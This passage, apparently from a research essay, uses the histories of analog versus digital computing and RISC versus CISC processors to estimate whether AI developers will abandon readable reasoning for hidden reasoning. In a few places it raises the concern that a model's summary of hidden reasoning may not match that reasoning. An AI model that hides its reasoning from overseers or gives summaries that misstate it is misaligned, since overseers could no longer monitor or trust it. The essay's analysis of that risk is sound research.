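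A better design can lose, but before accepting that one did, a scorer needs a measurement of its advantage by someone with no stake in the result, and evidence of an obstacle that an owner with money and foresight could not have removed. Among AI developers, obstacles to a more capable design look fairly weak, because each company chooses its own design and keeps most of the profit from a better one. Readable reasoning is more like the coal wagons, since many of the people who benefit from it don't choose the design.

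### How well people have forecast technology

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. A panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computers and communication (Albright 2002, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*). Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the list for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, believes Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. Even if they expected only 65 to 90, they were overconfident.

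*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts, and only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecaster looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually. This is a good reason to score winner and timing separately, although experts may have chosen safer events to predict. Predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late, so there is no standard number of years to add to an engineer's prediction. As in Albright's study, forecasts about computers did better than most, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why.

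Long-range forecasts have had some success outside technology. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked probabilities that forecasters gave in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but they did not do better on every subject.

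None of this gives a success rate that a forecaster could apply directly to hidden reasoning. Most of the technology forecasts concerned whether something would arrive, and being good at predicting that doesn't make someone good at choosing between two existing designs. Muehlhauser, in an article for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also found that earlier evaluations, including the one by Fye and colleagues, shared many serious limitations. Vague wording is one difficulty. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the larger 2012 study behind Fye's paper, which included a warning against forecasts with no date, measure or testable event. Many old arguments about computer design have the same defect and often have to be left unscored.

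### How the cases can mislead

Writers tend to pick the history that suits them. Muehlhauser points out in the Open Philanthropy version of the same article that people who believe in long-range forecasting list predictions that look prescient, while people who doubt it list famous failures. Dramatic contests also get more attention than ones in which two designs divided the work. One safeguard is to include contests with mixed outcomes, such as RISC against CISC, and to cover cases in which people gave up readability as well as cases in which they kept it. This only partly corrects the bias, because all of these contests are well known and nobody chose them at random from the history of computing.

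People also remember arguments that proved right and forget equally good ones that failed. Later historians make this worse by copying from one another. Liebowitz and Margolis found 28 citations of David's keyboard article in 1994 alone, the great majority uncritical, and they doubted that the modern writers who relied on the Navy study had ever read it. The scoring therefore starts from documents of the time wherever they survive, and covers the losing side's best argument as well as the winner's.

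People can change what counts as winning after the event. Betamax, for example, lost as a format for recording television at home but won as one for editing it for broadcast. The scorer should therefore take the job from the original argument and check which design people chose for new systems doing that job. Machines already in use are a poor guide because owners may keep an obsolete one for years after they would have stopped buying it. If the winner adopted the loser's main idea, the scorer should record both the win and the adoption, or supporters of either side will be able to claim victory.

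The hardest problem to fix is the small number of cases. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) set out to verify at least 400 forecasts in order to compare methods, time frames and fields statistically. There are only three main contests between computing designs. Even if the more efficient design had won all three, that would be weak evidence of a rule, since a fair coin lands heads three times in a row one time in eight. The contests also weren't independent, because steadily cheaper transistors influenced them all. They can give a rough starting probability with a wide range around it, and one more contest that went the other way would change the record from three out of three to three out of four.

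## Analog and digital computers

The oldest of the three contests concerned how a machine should represent numbers. An analog computer represents a number as the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage or the angle of a shaft, while a digital computer represents it as a row of digits. Engineers used both kinds for about thirty years after the Second World War, sometimes on the same problem, before digital machines took over almost completely. The contest somewhat resembles the one over hidden reasoning, because both set continuous quantities against discrete symbols. The resemblance is limited, since a language model's hidden states are themselves stored as digital numbers.

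### One equation, two machines

Suppose a quantity *y* shrinks at a rate equal to its current size:

dy/dt = −y

If *y* starts at 1, it should fall to about 0.368 by the time *t* reaches 1.

The analog approach is to find a physical quantity that obeys the same equation, such as the voltage on a capacitor as it drains through a resistor. An engineer can choose a resistor that makes the voltage fall at the right rate, charge the capacitor to 1 volt, wait one second and read the answer on a meter, without the circuit doing any arithmetic.

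Vannevar Bush's differential analyzer, which MIT completed in about 1931, worked on the same principle with rotating parts. Its main component was the integrator, a wheel resting on a turning disc. The farther the wheel is from the disc's centre, the more it rotates for each turn of the disc. If the disc's turning represents time and the wheel's distance from the centre represents *y*, the wheel's total rotation adds up *y* over time. To solve the equation, the operator uses gears to make the wheel's rotation control its position, so that it moves towards the centre as it turns. Lord Kelvin had worked out how to connect integrators in 1876, but according to Care's *A Chronology of Analogue Computing*, such a machine needed an amplifier strong enough to drive the feedback, and Bush was the first to have one. The analyzer drew its answer as a curve. To solve a different equation, operators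 had to rearrange the gears and shafts by hand, which Quanta Magazine's *What Is Analog Computing* (2024) describes as laborious.

ENIAC, the first programmable electronic digital computer, ran its first successful program in 1946. A digital machine approximates smooth change with small steps. Suppose a quantity *y* starts at 1 and falls at a rate equal to its current value. With time steps of 0.1, *y* loses a tenth of its value at each step, going from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81, and reaches 0.349 after ten steps. Smaller steps take more arithmetic but get closer to the true answer of about 0.3679: a hundred steps of 0.01 give 0.366, and a thousand steps of 0.001 give 0.3677.

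Presper Eckert and John Mauchly designed ENIAC for problems that people had been solving on differential analyzers. In a passage of their patent that Care quotes, they granted that these analog machines were "exceedingly rapid" but said the machines could solve only a limited class of problems.

### Von Neumann's argument from noise

People argued for digital machines before reliable ones existed. In 1885 the engineer Hele Shaw presented a review of mechanical integrators, and Henry Babbage, whose father Charles had designed mechanical calculators, commented on it. Babbage said that arithmetical machines gave absolutely accurate results, the same for every operator, and that once reliable ones became common, all but the simplest integrators would become obsolete. Shaw disagreed, saying that the two kinds of machine did different work and there was plenty for both. As Care points out, Shaw's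 view prevailed for more than fifty years, since nobody built a reliable digital computer until the 1940s.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design several early digital computers, put numbers to the argument in a September 1948 lecture (*The General and Logical Theory of Automata*). When an analog machine multiplies two numbers, random fluctuations in its mechanism always add a small, unknown error to the product. A digital machine makes errors too, because the product of two ten-digit numbers has up to twenty digits and a ten-digit machine must round the result to ten. The important difference was therefore the size of the error, which is about 1 part in 10 billion for the ten-digit machine.

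Von Neumann judged that, with the technology of 1948, an analog precision of 1 in 1,000 was easy to achieve, 1 in 10,000 somewhat difficult, 1 in 100,000 very difficult and 1 in a million impossible. To make a digital machine more precise, its builder only had to add decimal places, and each new place enlarged the machine by a smaller fraction than the one before. Going from three places to four made it a third larger, while going from ten to eleven made it a tenth larger.

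Few engineers need ten digits in an answer, and their measurements are seldom better than 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, explained why the digits matter anyway. Random errors partly cancel, so over *N* operations they grow only by a factor of about √*N*. To turn an error of 1 in 10¹² into 1 in 1,000 this way would take 10¹⁸ operations, far more than any machine of the time could do. But later operations can also magnify earlier errors. If each operation enlarges the existing error by 5 percent, 425 of them in a row enlarge it a billionfold:

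1.05⁴²⁵ ≈ 10⁹

On the same assumption, an analog machine that starts with an error of 1 in 10,000 would have an error of 1 in 10 after about 142 operations. The 5 percent is only an illustration, since programmers work hard to keep errors from growing. Von Neumann relied more on experience, which had shown that ten or twelve digits were worth having on any reasonably complicated problem.

This argument concerns long chains of dependent steps and is much weaker for short calculations or ones in which noise averages out. Von Neumann strengthened the digital case in 1956 by showing how to build more reliable gates out of less reliable ones, as *von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic* recounts. Reasoning in discrete tokens may have a similar advantage. But neither the lecture nor the book predicted that analog computers would disappear, and the book described machines that combined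 analog and digital parts.

### What a bit of precision costs

Later engineers put a price in energy on analog precision. In an electronic circuit, heat makes the voltage on a capacitor jitter by a typical amount of

√(*kT*/*C*)

where *T* is the temperature, *C* is the capacitance and *k* is a constant of physics. One more bit of precision means telling apart twice as many levels within the same range of voltage, so the jitter has to halve. Because of the square root, that takes four times the capacitance, and charging the larger capacitor takes four times the energy. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, uses this relation for neural network chips, and Khanna (2019) teaches it in a course on circuits that convert between analog and digital signals.

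Going from 8 bits to 16 therefore multiplies the analog energy by 4⁸, or 65,536. A digital circuit needs about twice as many elementary steps to add 16-bit numbers as to add 8-bit ones. For multiplication it needs about four times as many, because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. The table shows how each cost grows from its own level at 8 bits:

| Bits | Analog, with thermal noise as the limit | Digital addition | Digital multiplication |
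|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 256 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2 | 4 |

Columbia Engineering's *The Unbelievable Zombie Comeback of Analog Computing* attributes the limited accuracy of the old machines to manufacturing tolerances and wear. These, rather than thermal noise, held back Bush's analyzer. Better workmanship or calibration can reduce such errors but can't remove thermal noise. The formula thus gives the minimum resources an analog circuit needs, while von Neumann's 1948 scale of difficulty reflects what builders could do at the time.

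The table also doesn't show which design is more efficient at 8 bits. In *Analog Versus Digital*, Sarpeshkar (1998) compared the two and proposed that the most efficient computer would be a mixture, with the information spread over many wires and a moderate precision on each. At low precision, analog is more efficient because one wire can carry several bits and the physics of the circuit performs the operation directly. For example, two currents that flow into the same wire add up without any logic gates. At high precision, digital is more efficient because each wire carries only one bit, whereas a single analog wire would have to be almost free of noise.

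Sarpeshkar (2014), in *Analog synthetic biology*, extended the analysis to living cells. Adding two 8-bit numbers inside a yeast cell would take about 129 logic gates in a digital design, but two genes in an analog one. Analog addition used less power up to nearly 10 bits of precision, or up to about 7 under different assumptions. The precision above which digital uses less power depends on the task and the technology. For chips, Murmann estimates that it is typically about 8 bits, or roughly 1 part in 256.

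So the precision argument and the energy requirements together imply that analog machines should remain in use for short, fast jobs where a rough answer is good enough, even if digital machines take over the rest.

### Thirty more years of analog

Analog computers were a genuine alternative to digital ones from the late 1940s until the 1970s, according to Small's *The Analogue Alternative*, and had considerable success in the design and simulation of rockets, aircraft and manned spacecraft. Engineers also used them in nuclear engineering, medicine and the control of industrial plants, according to Bissell's *A great disappearing act* (2004). Some of the machines were hybrids with digital parts.

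Most of these computers were electronic and used voltages in place of rotating shafts. Early electronic models were much less precise than the wheels and discs they replaced. Von Neumann estimated that mechanical devices could keep the error of a single step to 1 part in 10,000 or better, while electrical ones rarely did much better than 1 in 100. Even while he was arguing for more precision, many engineers bought the less precise electronic machines because they were smaller, cheaper, faster and easier to move.

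Speed was a large part of the appeal of analog computers. In the US Navy's Project Cyclone, engineers simulated a guided missile in three dimensions on an analog computer in about one minute. Checking the answer on digital computers took 60 to 130 hours. The analog machine was roughly 3,600 to 7,800 times faster because all its parts worked at once, while the digital machine did one operation after another.

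Bissell writes that analog computers had, with a few exceptions, fallen out of use by the mid-1970s. Care, citing Small, says significant use continued well into the late 1970s. The Anacom, an electrical analog computer in Pittsburgh, was still running in 1991.

### Engineers who wanted to see the problem

Many engineers liked analog computers because they could see and feel the problem in them. Each part of the machine corresponded to something in the system under study. An engineer could find out what a stiffer spring would do by turning a knob and watching the curve change. George Philbrick, who built an early electronic simulator for industrial control, wrote in a 1940 memo that anyone who could follow a flow diagram could now demonstrate what had been mathematicians' work. The economist A. W. Phillips built a hydraulic model in which coloured water stood for the flow of money through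 a national economy. The model was accurate only to about 5 percent, but spectators could watch a change in one part spread to the rest.

Direct access to intermediate quantities is the closest parallel to readable reasoning in this contest, and engineers sometimes gave up part of it to use fewer amplifiers, even while they stayed with analog. Bissell explains that the obvious way to wire up an equation used many amplifiers in a chain. An arrangement with feedback needed fewer, but the engineer could no longer directly access some of the intermediate quantities.

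Digital computers later offered much of what the engineers had liked about analog ones. In the simulation program Simulink, users connect blocks on a screen much as their predecessors connected amplifiers, and read the results from a picture of an oscilloscope. Once digital machines were powerful enough, programmers could add a readable display to a calculation that nobody could follow by eye.

Hidden reasoning might go the same way if researchers learn to translate hidden states into words. But a Simulink diagram specifies the calculation that the computer carries out, whereas a summary that a model writes after hidden reasoning may not match that reasoning. The engineers also wanted to understand a missile or a factory, and had no reason to doubt that the computer itself was working as intended. It is also hard to tell how much their preference for a machine they could understand affected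 this contest, because for many years that machine was also the faster one.

### Why digital won when it did

Digital machines were already far more precise in 1948, so precision alone can't explain why aerospace engineers switched to them twenty-five years later. The clearest candidate explanation is that digital parts became cheaper and faster. Transistors and then integrated circuits made digital processing cheaper, more reliable and more versatile. As a rough check, closing a speed gap of 3,600 to 7,800 times takes about 12 or 13 doublings. Assuming digital speed doubled every two years, that would take about 25 years and end in the early or middle 1970s.

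Programmability also mattered. An analog computer had to be rewired for each new problem and needed more amplifiers for a larger one. A digital computer with its program in memory could switch problems by loading another program, and could handle a larger problem by running longer. It could also do payrolls and keep accounts, for which an integrator is useless. Bissell considers this larger market, particularly in business, one of the reasons for the change to digital. More customers meant more money for better chips and software, an example of the increasing returns in Arthur's model.

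Bissell finds no single cause for analog's decline. The publisher's description of Small's book says that non-technical factors, such as "military enterprise" and the working practices of analog engineers, mattered most. Military buyers were certainly important, since they or their contractors paid for most of the early projects that Bissell lists. But those buyers may have switched to digital partly because its parts were getting cheaper, so the influence of military buyers is hard to separate from that of price. Precision seems to have decided the contest early for long numerical calculations. For simulation, cheap parts and easy programming seem to have mattered more.

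### Analog chips for neural networks

Neural networks have revived research on analog computing because they tolerate low precision. Murmann cites work in which trained networks ran with numbers of 4 bits or fewer, a precision at which analog has the advantage over digital. Training tends to need at least 8 bits.

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying a list of inputs by a grid of weights. *ROMER* (2026) describes how an analog in-memory chip does this. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory device, meaning how easily current flows through it, and applies each input as a voltage. The current through a device is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in each column add up on a shared wire. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts and conductances of 3 and 4 units, the column carries 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.0 units of current, which is the weighted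 sum of the inputs.

The main saving comes from leaving the weights where they are. In Murmann's figures for one generation of chips, a 16-bit multiplication and addition costs about 75 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), while reading a single byte from a small memory costs about 1,000. However, digital designers can also put arithmetic inside the memory. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, a paper from IBM, Micron and the University of Patras, compare their new analog chip with earlier analog ones and with a digital chip of this kind:

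| Memory used | Type | Weights stored | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND flash (2026, the new chip) | Analog | 24 million | 4.2 |
| Phase-change memory (2023) | Analog | 8.5 million | 20 |
| Phase-change memory (2023) | Analog | 4 million | 9.76 |
| Resistive memory (2025) | Analog | 64,000 | 20.7 |
| NOR flash (2022) | Analog | 76 million | 5.2 |
| SRAM (2026) | Digital | 128,000 | 62.84 |

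The digital chip does three times as many operations per watt as the best analog one, and it uses 8-bit weights, while the new analog chip achieves the equivalent of 3 bits at the efficiency shown. But the digital chip holds only 128,000 weights, so it would have to reload them constantly to run a large model, and its efficiency figure leaves out the energy for reloading. The new analog chip's main advance is its density of 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, about 35 times that of the digital chip.

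The team tested it on a network of 11 million weights that classifies small images, with some operations still run in ordinary software. Accuracy fell from 96.4 to 96.0 percent with 10 categories, and from 79.8 to 76.6 percent with 100. The greater loss on the harder task suggests that long reasoning may also lose accuracy on such hardware.

Analog chips do not run the leading language models. Narayanan and colleagues say that, until this prototype, analog in-memory computing had not shown a path to the capacity that modern models need. The prototype is still far from that capacity. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) puts a current frontier model at a trillion weights, which would fill about 40,000 of these chips.

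That paper proposes to gain efficiency by giving up programmability and building analog hardware that can run only one model, perhaps with a small adjustable part. The hardware's owner, somewhat like Bush's operators, would have a fast machine that is hard to adapt to a new problem. A team at the University of Southern California has tried to overcome analog's other old weakness, low precision, with circuits that use low-precision devices for high-precision work. The team's leader, Joshua Yang, claims similar precision to digital at orders of magnitude higher efficiency (USC Viterbi). If such designs succeed commercially, the verdict on analog will need revising, but digital hardware still did this work in 2026.

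### The score

| Argument | Winner | Reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage, 1885: accurate arithmetical machines will replace nearly all integrators | Right | Partly right | No date given; it took about 90 years |
| Shaw, 1885: both kinds will keep a wide field of use | Right for decades, wrong in the end | Right while digital machines were slow or did not exist | No date given |
| Von Neumann, 1948: digital machines can reduce noise far below any analog level | Right, though only by implication | Right for long calculations, incomplete for simulation | No date given; simulation took about 25 years |

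Von Neumann's mechanism was real and had an enormous effect, but it didn't decide the contest for users who could accept approximate answers. The best argument for analog computers, that they were faster and easier to understand, was correct for a long time. It failed when digital parts improved, which no comparison of the two kinds of machine in 1948 would have shown.

The contest between analog and digital computers gives limited support to the rule that the more efficient design wins. Digital computers were more efficient for precise work and analog computers for fast simulation, but digital computers took over both jobs. They were more general and had a larger market to fund their improvement. In AI today, the most general design is arguably a model that can reason in both text and hidden states, but readable text has more tools and training data, so generality and market size favor different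 designs.

Digital machines took twenty-five years to replace analog ones in simulation after a sound argument had been made for them. A similar delay would put a switch to hidden reasoning well past the end of 2030, which is only four years away. But AI developers replace their models much more often than laboratories replaced analog computers, the largest of which cost as much as a million dollars in the 1950s, so the switch could happen much faster once it became worthwhile.

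## RISC and CISC processors

As laboratories were giving up analog machines, designers of digital ones began to disagree about how much a single command to the processor should do. A processor's instruction set is the set of commands it accepts, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, and every program runs as a sequence of these instructions. The Mark 1 of 1948 had seven instructions. The VAX, a minicomputer that DEC introduced in 1977, had hundreds, including one that could evaluate a whole polynomial (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, *Instruction Sets and Beyond*, 1985).

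Around 1980, a few researchers proposed going back to processors with a short list of simple instructions. They called this design a reduced instruction set computer, or RISC, and the prevailing design a complex instruction set computer, or CISC.

### One instruction against four

The VAX computer had an instruction called INDEX, which checked that a requested position was in a numbered list and calculated where in memory that entry was. *The Case for the Reduced Instruction Set Computer* (Patterson and Ditzel, 1980) reports that four simple VAX instructions (a comparison, a jump, an addition and a multiplication) did the same job 45 percent faster. The gain rose to 60 percent if the compiler, which translates a program into instructions, took advantage of lists whose numbering starts at zero.

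The VAX ran its complex instructions from microcode, an interpreter inside the processor with its own program memory. A single INDEX instruction therefore started a small built-in program, which could be slower than four simpler instructions that a compiler had chosen for the specific case.

The time a program takes is the product of three quantities:

time = instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

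A cycle is one tick of the processor's clock. In this invented example, the machine with simple instructions executes twice as many of them and still finishes in less than half the time:

| | Complex instructions | Simple instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions executed | 100 million | 200 million |
| Cycles per instruction | 10 | 2 |
| Time per cycle | 50 nanoseconds | 50 nanoseconds |
| Running time | 50 seconds | 20 seconds |

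An extra instruction can also slow down programs that never use it, because the added circuitry may lengthen every cycle. Suppose a new instruction cuts the number of instructions in a program by 5 percent but makes each cycle 10 percent longer. The program then takes 4.5 percent longer to run (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). Patterson and Ditzel wanted designers to check whether each proposed instruction would save more time than it added, and had seen little hard evidence that complicated ones did.

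### The argument of 1980

Patterson and Ditzel thought instruction sets had grown partly because of conditions that no longer held. In the early 1950s, the IBM 701's processor was about ten times as fast as its memory, so building an operation into the processor saved many slow fetches. By 1980 memory chips were fast, and caches, which keep recently used data close to the processor, had narrowed the gap further. Instruction sets had also grown for commercial reasons, since a long list of powerful instructions helped sell a computer, and designers seldom removed any because new models had to run old programs.

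Programs used few of these instructions. With one IBM compiler, 10 instructions accounted for 80 percent of those executed, and 30 accounted for 99 percent. The rest still took effort to design and correct. DEC took six months to design and start delivering its early PDP-1, but at least three years for a machine like the VAX. The VAX's microcode had already received more than 50 corrections.

Patterson and Ditzel therefore forecast that the next generation of single-chip computers might be more effective as RISCs than as CISCs. They expected the advantage to last, because a RISC "can always stay one step ahead of the comparable CISC". Once a complex processor fitted on a chip, a simple one would have room to spare for pipelining, which means starting one instruction before the previous one has finished, and once the complex processor had pipelining, the simple one would have caches. The argument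 depended on chip space staying scarce, and they expected transistors to be scarce for at least ten years.

Douglas Clark and William Strecker, engineers at DEC, replied in the same issue of the journal. According to The Chip Letter's *RISC on a Chip*, they objected that no real hardware supported the claims. That was a fair point in 1980, when Patterson's project at Berkeley was a few months old and the best evidence from a working machine came from IBM's experimental 801. The 801 ran some programs about five times as fast as a large IBM computer of the day, but most of its details were still unpublished.

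Patterson's students then designed a chip, RISC I, with 31 instructions. The Berkeley papers reported that RISC I and its successor were two to four times as fast as machines like the VAX and the Motorola 68000. Colwell and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted that the chips were fast but questioned the reason. RISC I had 138 registers, which are storage places inside the processor, arranged in overlapping groups. When one part of a program calls another, a processor normally has to save its registers to memory. RISC I could switch to the next group instead, a technique that doesn't require a small instruction set.

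The Carnegie Mellon team simulated the VAX and the 68000 with such groups of registers added, and RISC I with them removed, on Berkeley's own test programs. They counted the bytes that passed between processor and memory. On programs with many calls, the extra registers cut this traffic markedly for the two CISCs, and removing them raised it for RISC I. Some of the test programs did little except make calls. In three of them, calls caused 66 to 92 percent of the memory traffic on an unmodified 68000. So part of RISC I's lead came from a feature that any processor could have had. But the team didn't measure running time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lead came from simple instructions.

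A comparison between hidden and written reasoning can go wrong in the same way, if the two models also differ in size or training.

### Instructions closer to what programmers write

Many designers had defended complex instructions as easier to read. Programmers wrote in languages with lists, loops and procedures, while processors offered additions and jumps. Designers called this difference the "semantic gap" and expected to narrow it with instructions that looked more like the programmer's own statements. In a 1985 review of the debate, Patterson listed the expected benefits of richer instruction sets, including simpler compilers and relief from rising software costs.

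Compilers had trouble using these instructions because a complex one often did nearly, but not exactly, what a language needed. When programmers adapted a C compiler to the VAX, one elaborate way of addressing memory caused over half the bugs. Dennis Ritchie, who created C, was less critical of the VAX. In *1988 Netnews posting about 1977 VAX perceptions*, hosted on the Bell Labs site, he wrote that its instructions for calling procedures "do indeed do just what you want, but are too slow".

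Patterson and Ditzel argued that hardware didn't need to resemble a high-level language. Programmers should be able to write and debug in such a language and get error messages in its terms, but it didn't matter to them whether complex hardware or a good compiler made that possible. This view largely prevailed, and the readable version of a program moved entirely into software.

RISC is a limited precedent for giving up readable reasoning. As with Simulink's diagrams, the readable version comes first and the machine's instructions are derived from it, whereas a summary of hidden reasoning would come after the reasoning it describes.

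Intel's 432, a set of chips designed for programs in the language Ada, took the older approach further than the VAX did. It also checked every memory access to make sure the program had permission to use the data, so it was one of the few designs in the contest with something like oversight built in. It took 10 to 20 times as long as a VAX to run small test programs, and the product failed.

RISC supporters blamed the 432's failure on its complexity. Colwell and colleagues examined cycle-by-cycle simulations of the chip and found more ordinary faults. Its compiler did almost no optimisation, and the processor spent 25 to 40 percent of its time waiting for memory, compared with only 3 percent held up by decoding complicated instructions. Protection slowed the chip modestly. One test program would have run 20 percent faster if the programmer could have turned off the protected form of procedure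 call where it wasn't needed. The 432's failure is therefore poor evidence that buyers reject safety checks for being slow, since they had many other reasons to reject the chip.

### A VAX and a MIPS machine of similar build

Clark returned to the question in 1991 with Dileep Bhandarkar, also of DEC. They compared DEC's VAX 8700 with the M/2000 from MIPS, a company that grew out of another early RISC project, at Stanford. The two machines had similar internal organisation, which removed much of the confusion that Colwell's team had complained about. Bhandarkar and Clark ran nine standard test programs and counted events with a hardware monitor on the VAX and a software monitor on the MIPS machine.

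The MIPS machine executed roughly twice as many instructions as the VAX, but each took far fewer cycles. The VAX therefore needed 2.7 times as many cycles per program on average, with ratios ranging from just under 2 to almost 4. *Power Struggles* (Blem, Menon and Sankaralingam, 2013) quotes the conclusion that RISC, as represented by MIPS, gave "a significant processor performance advantage".

This is the strongest evidence in the case for the mechanism that Patterson and Ditzel had proposed, and it came from an engineer who had challenged them. However, DEC was already selling computers with MIPS processors by then, so it no longer had an interest only in defending CISC. The test also covered only one CISC design, which was unusually elaborate. A CISC with simpler common instructions might not have been so far behind.

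### Simple operations inside x86 chips

The x86 instruction set began with Intel's 8086 in 1978 and was used in the IBM PC and its many imitators. By the late 1980s, RISC processors from MIPS, Sun and others were improving quickly and had taken much of the market for engineering workstations. DEC replaced the VAX as its main line with a RISC design of its own, the Alpha. Intel couldn't make the same switch without abandoning the software its customers owned.

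The Pentium Pro of 1995 translated each x86 instruction, in hardware, into one or more simple internal operations. An instruction to add a number in memory to a register, for example, became a fetch followed by an addition. The chip could then use techniques that RISC designers had been using, such as pipelining and starting several operations at once. One of its lead designers, Robert Colwell, had complained ten years earlier that people treated RISC and CISC as a choice between two camps.

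Translation required a longer pipeline, extra circuits, and microcode for the complex instructions that remained. Patterson (2013), in *RISC versus CISC Wars in the PrePC and PC Eras*, calls this overhead a "CISC tax." In a comparison that Blem and colleagues cite, Bhandarkar found that the Pentium Pro reached 80 to 90 percent of the performance of DEC's Alpha 21164, although the Alpha was more than twice as fast on programs heavy in floating-point arithmetic.

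Patterson gives three reasons why Intel could handle the overhead of translation. Its factories could make smaller transistors than its rivals could get. The value of existing PC software kept growing. The translation circuits also took up a shrinking share of the chip as other parts grew. If they needed a million transistors, they would fill a fifth of a chip with five million but a thousandth of a chip with a billion. The prediction that a RISC would always stay a step ahead depended on transistors being scarce, so this growth removed its basis.

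### Does the instruction set still matter?

By the 2010s people were asking whether Arm chips, which are RISCs, used so little power because of their instruction set. Blem and colleagues tested two Arm chips and two Intel chips on 26 programs for phones, desktops and servers, using the same operating system and family of compilers. The table compares the faster chip of each kind, leaving out programs with extreme results.

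| Type of program | Time on Arm Cortex-A9, relative to Intel i7 | Cycles on Arm Cortex-A9, relative to Intel i7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Desktop, whole-number arithmetic | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| Desktop, floating-point arithmetic | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Server | 7.4 | 2.2 |

The Intel i7's clock ran 3.4 times as fast as the A9's, which accounts for the difference between the two columns. Most of the performance gap that remained after adjusting for clock speed had causes unrelated to the instruction set. The i7 could start four instructions per cycle, compared with two for the A9, and was much better at predicting which way a program would branch.

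Instruction counts were similar on both sides, except in some mathematical programs, because x86 has single instructions for functions such as sine and Arm needed long sequences. Compilers mostly chose simple x86 instructions, and in many of the tests each became fewer than 1.3 internal operations on average. The i7 drew about 24 watts and the A9 about 1.2, but Blem and colleagues attributed the difference to the speed each chip was designed for. They concluded that whether an instruction set is RISC or CISC "seems irrelevant". The engineering site Chips and Cheese reached the same conclusion in *ARM or x86?*.

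That conclusion rests partly on inference, because no two of the four chips differed only in instruction set, and their transistors came from three generations of manufacturing. The study also provides little evidence about who was right in 1980. It measured x86 after Intel had spent nearly two decades using translation hardware to mask the instruction set's drawbacks. By then, the circuits needed to do this had become cheap.

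### Itanium

Intel had also tried to replace x86. In 1994 it joined with Hewlett-Packard to develop a new instruction set. Itanium, the first processor to use it, went on sale in 2001. Many people in the industry expected Itanium to take over servers and eventually PCs.

Itanium extended the reasoning behind RISC. Chips like the Pentium Pro used a good deal of hardware to work out, as a program ran, which instructions could run at the same time. Itanium left most of that work to the compiler, which marked those instructions in advance, to free space on the chip for hardware that could run more of them at once.

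But a compiler has to schedule instructions before the program runs, when it often can't determine whether a piece of data will be in a fast cache or in slow main memory. A chip that schedules instructions as the program runs can execute others while it waits for data. Itanium also arrived years late and ran existing x86 programs slowly. In 2003 Intel's rival AMD sold chips that extended x86 to handle 64-bit numbers and addresses, one of Itanium's main attractions, and still ran old software at full speed. Intel adopted the extension the next year and shipped the last Itaniums in 2021.

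Itanium's backers argued plausibly that it would be more efficient, and they had the support of the largest company in the field. But the efficiency depended on compilers that nobody had yet managed to write, and buyers would have had to pay to switch before seeing any gain. Hidden reasoning is in a similar position, because its promised gain depends on training methods that don't yet work at scale.

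### Arm in phones, laptops and servers

RISC did better in markets where little existing software had to keep working. Arm licenses its designs to other companies, and its low-power processors spread through mobile phones before smartphones turned phones into general-purpose computers. By 2013 Arm dominated phones and tablets, while x86 dominated desktops and servers.

Arm has since entered the older markets as well. Apple began moving its Macs from x86 to Arm in 2020, and used translation software to run customers' old programs in the meantime. Arm had 13.6 percent of the desktop and laptop market in the third quarter of 2025, according to Mercury Research figures in heise online's *AMD takes further x86 market share from Intel*. Most of those Arm computers were Apple's, and nearly all the rest of the market was x86. *AMD and ARM gain market share as Intel slips* (2025) reports that Intel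 alone still had 64.2 percent of all the processors Mercury counted that quarter.

Servers are changing faster, and TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record* reports that shipments of Arm server chips nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Intel has also lost share to AMD, its x86 rival. HotHardware's *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share* reports that by the second quarter AMD had 34.1 percent of x86 processors and Intel had 65.9 percent. RISC-V, a free instruction set that began at Berkeley in 2010, is so far used mainly in small controllers inside other devices and hardly at all in PCs.

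Apple's switch is the part of this history most like the choice AI developers face. Apple controlled both the computer and its operating system, so it could impose a change that was much harder for the many separate companies that make Windows PCs and software. A leading AI developer has at least as much control over its own models.

### The score

| Argument | Winner | Reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
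| Patterson and Ditzel, 1980: the next single-chip computers will work better as RISCs | Right for workstations and phones, wrong for PCs | Right about speed; wrong that the lead would last | About right for workstations, which switched within ten years |
| Clark and Strecker, 1980: no real hardware supports the claims | Named none | Fair in 1980, but later tests supported RISC | Not applicable |
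| Colwell and colleagues, 1985: designers should combine ideas from both | Right, as x86 chips became hybrids | Right | No date given; it took about ten years |
| Itanium's backers, 1990s: a new instruction set will replace x86 | Wrong | Compilers could not deliver the expected gain | Wrong |

Among instruction sets that companies designed from scratch, RISC won almost completely. Since the 1980s, hardly anyone has launched a new complex instruction set for general use. In PCs, the old instruction set won, but only after Intel had adopted RISC's main idea. The more efficient design prevailed wherever buyers could start afresh, while elsewhere chipmakers adopted its methods without changing the interface.

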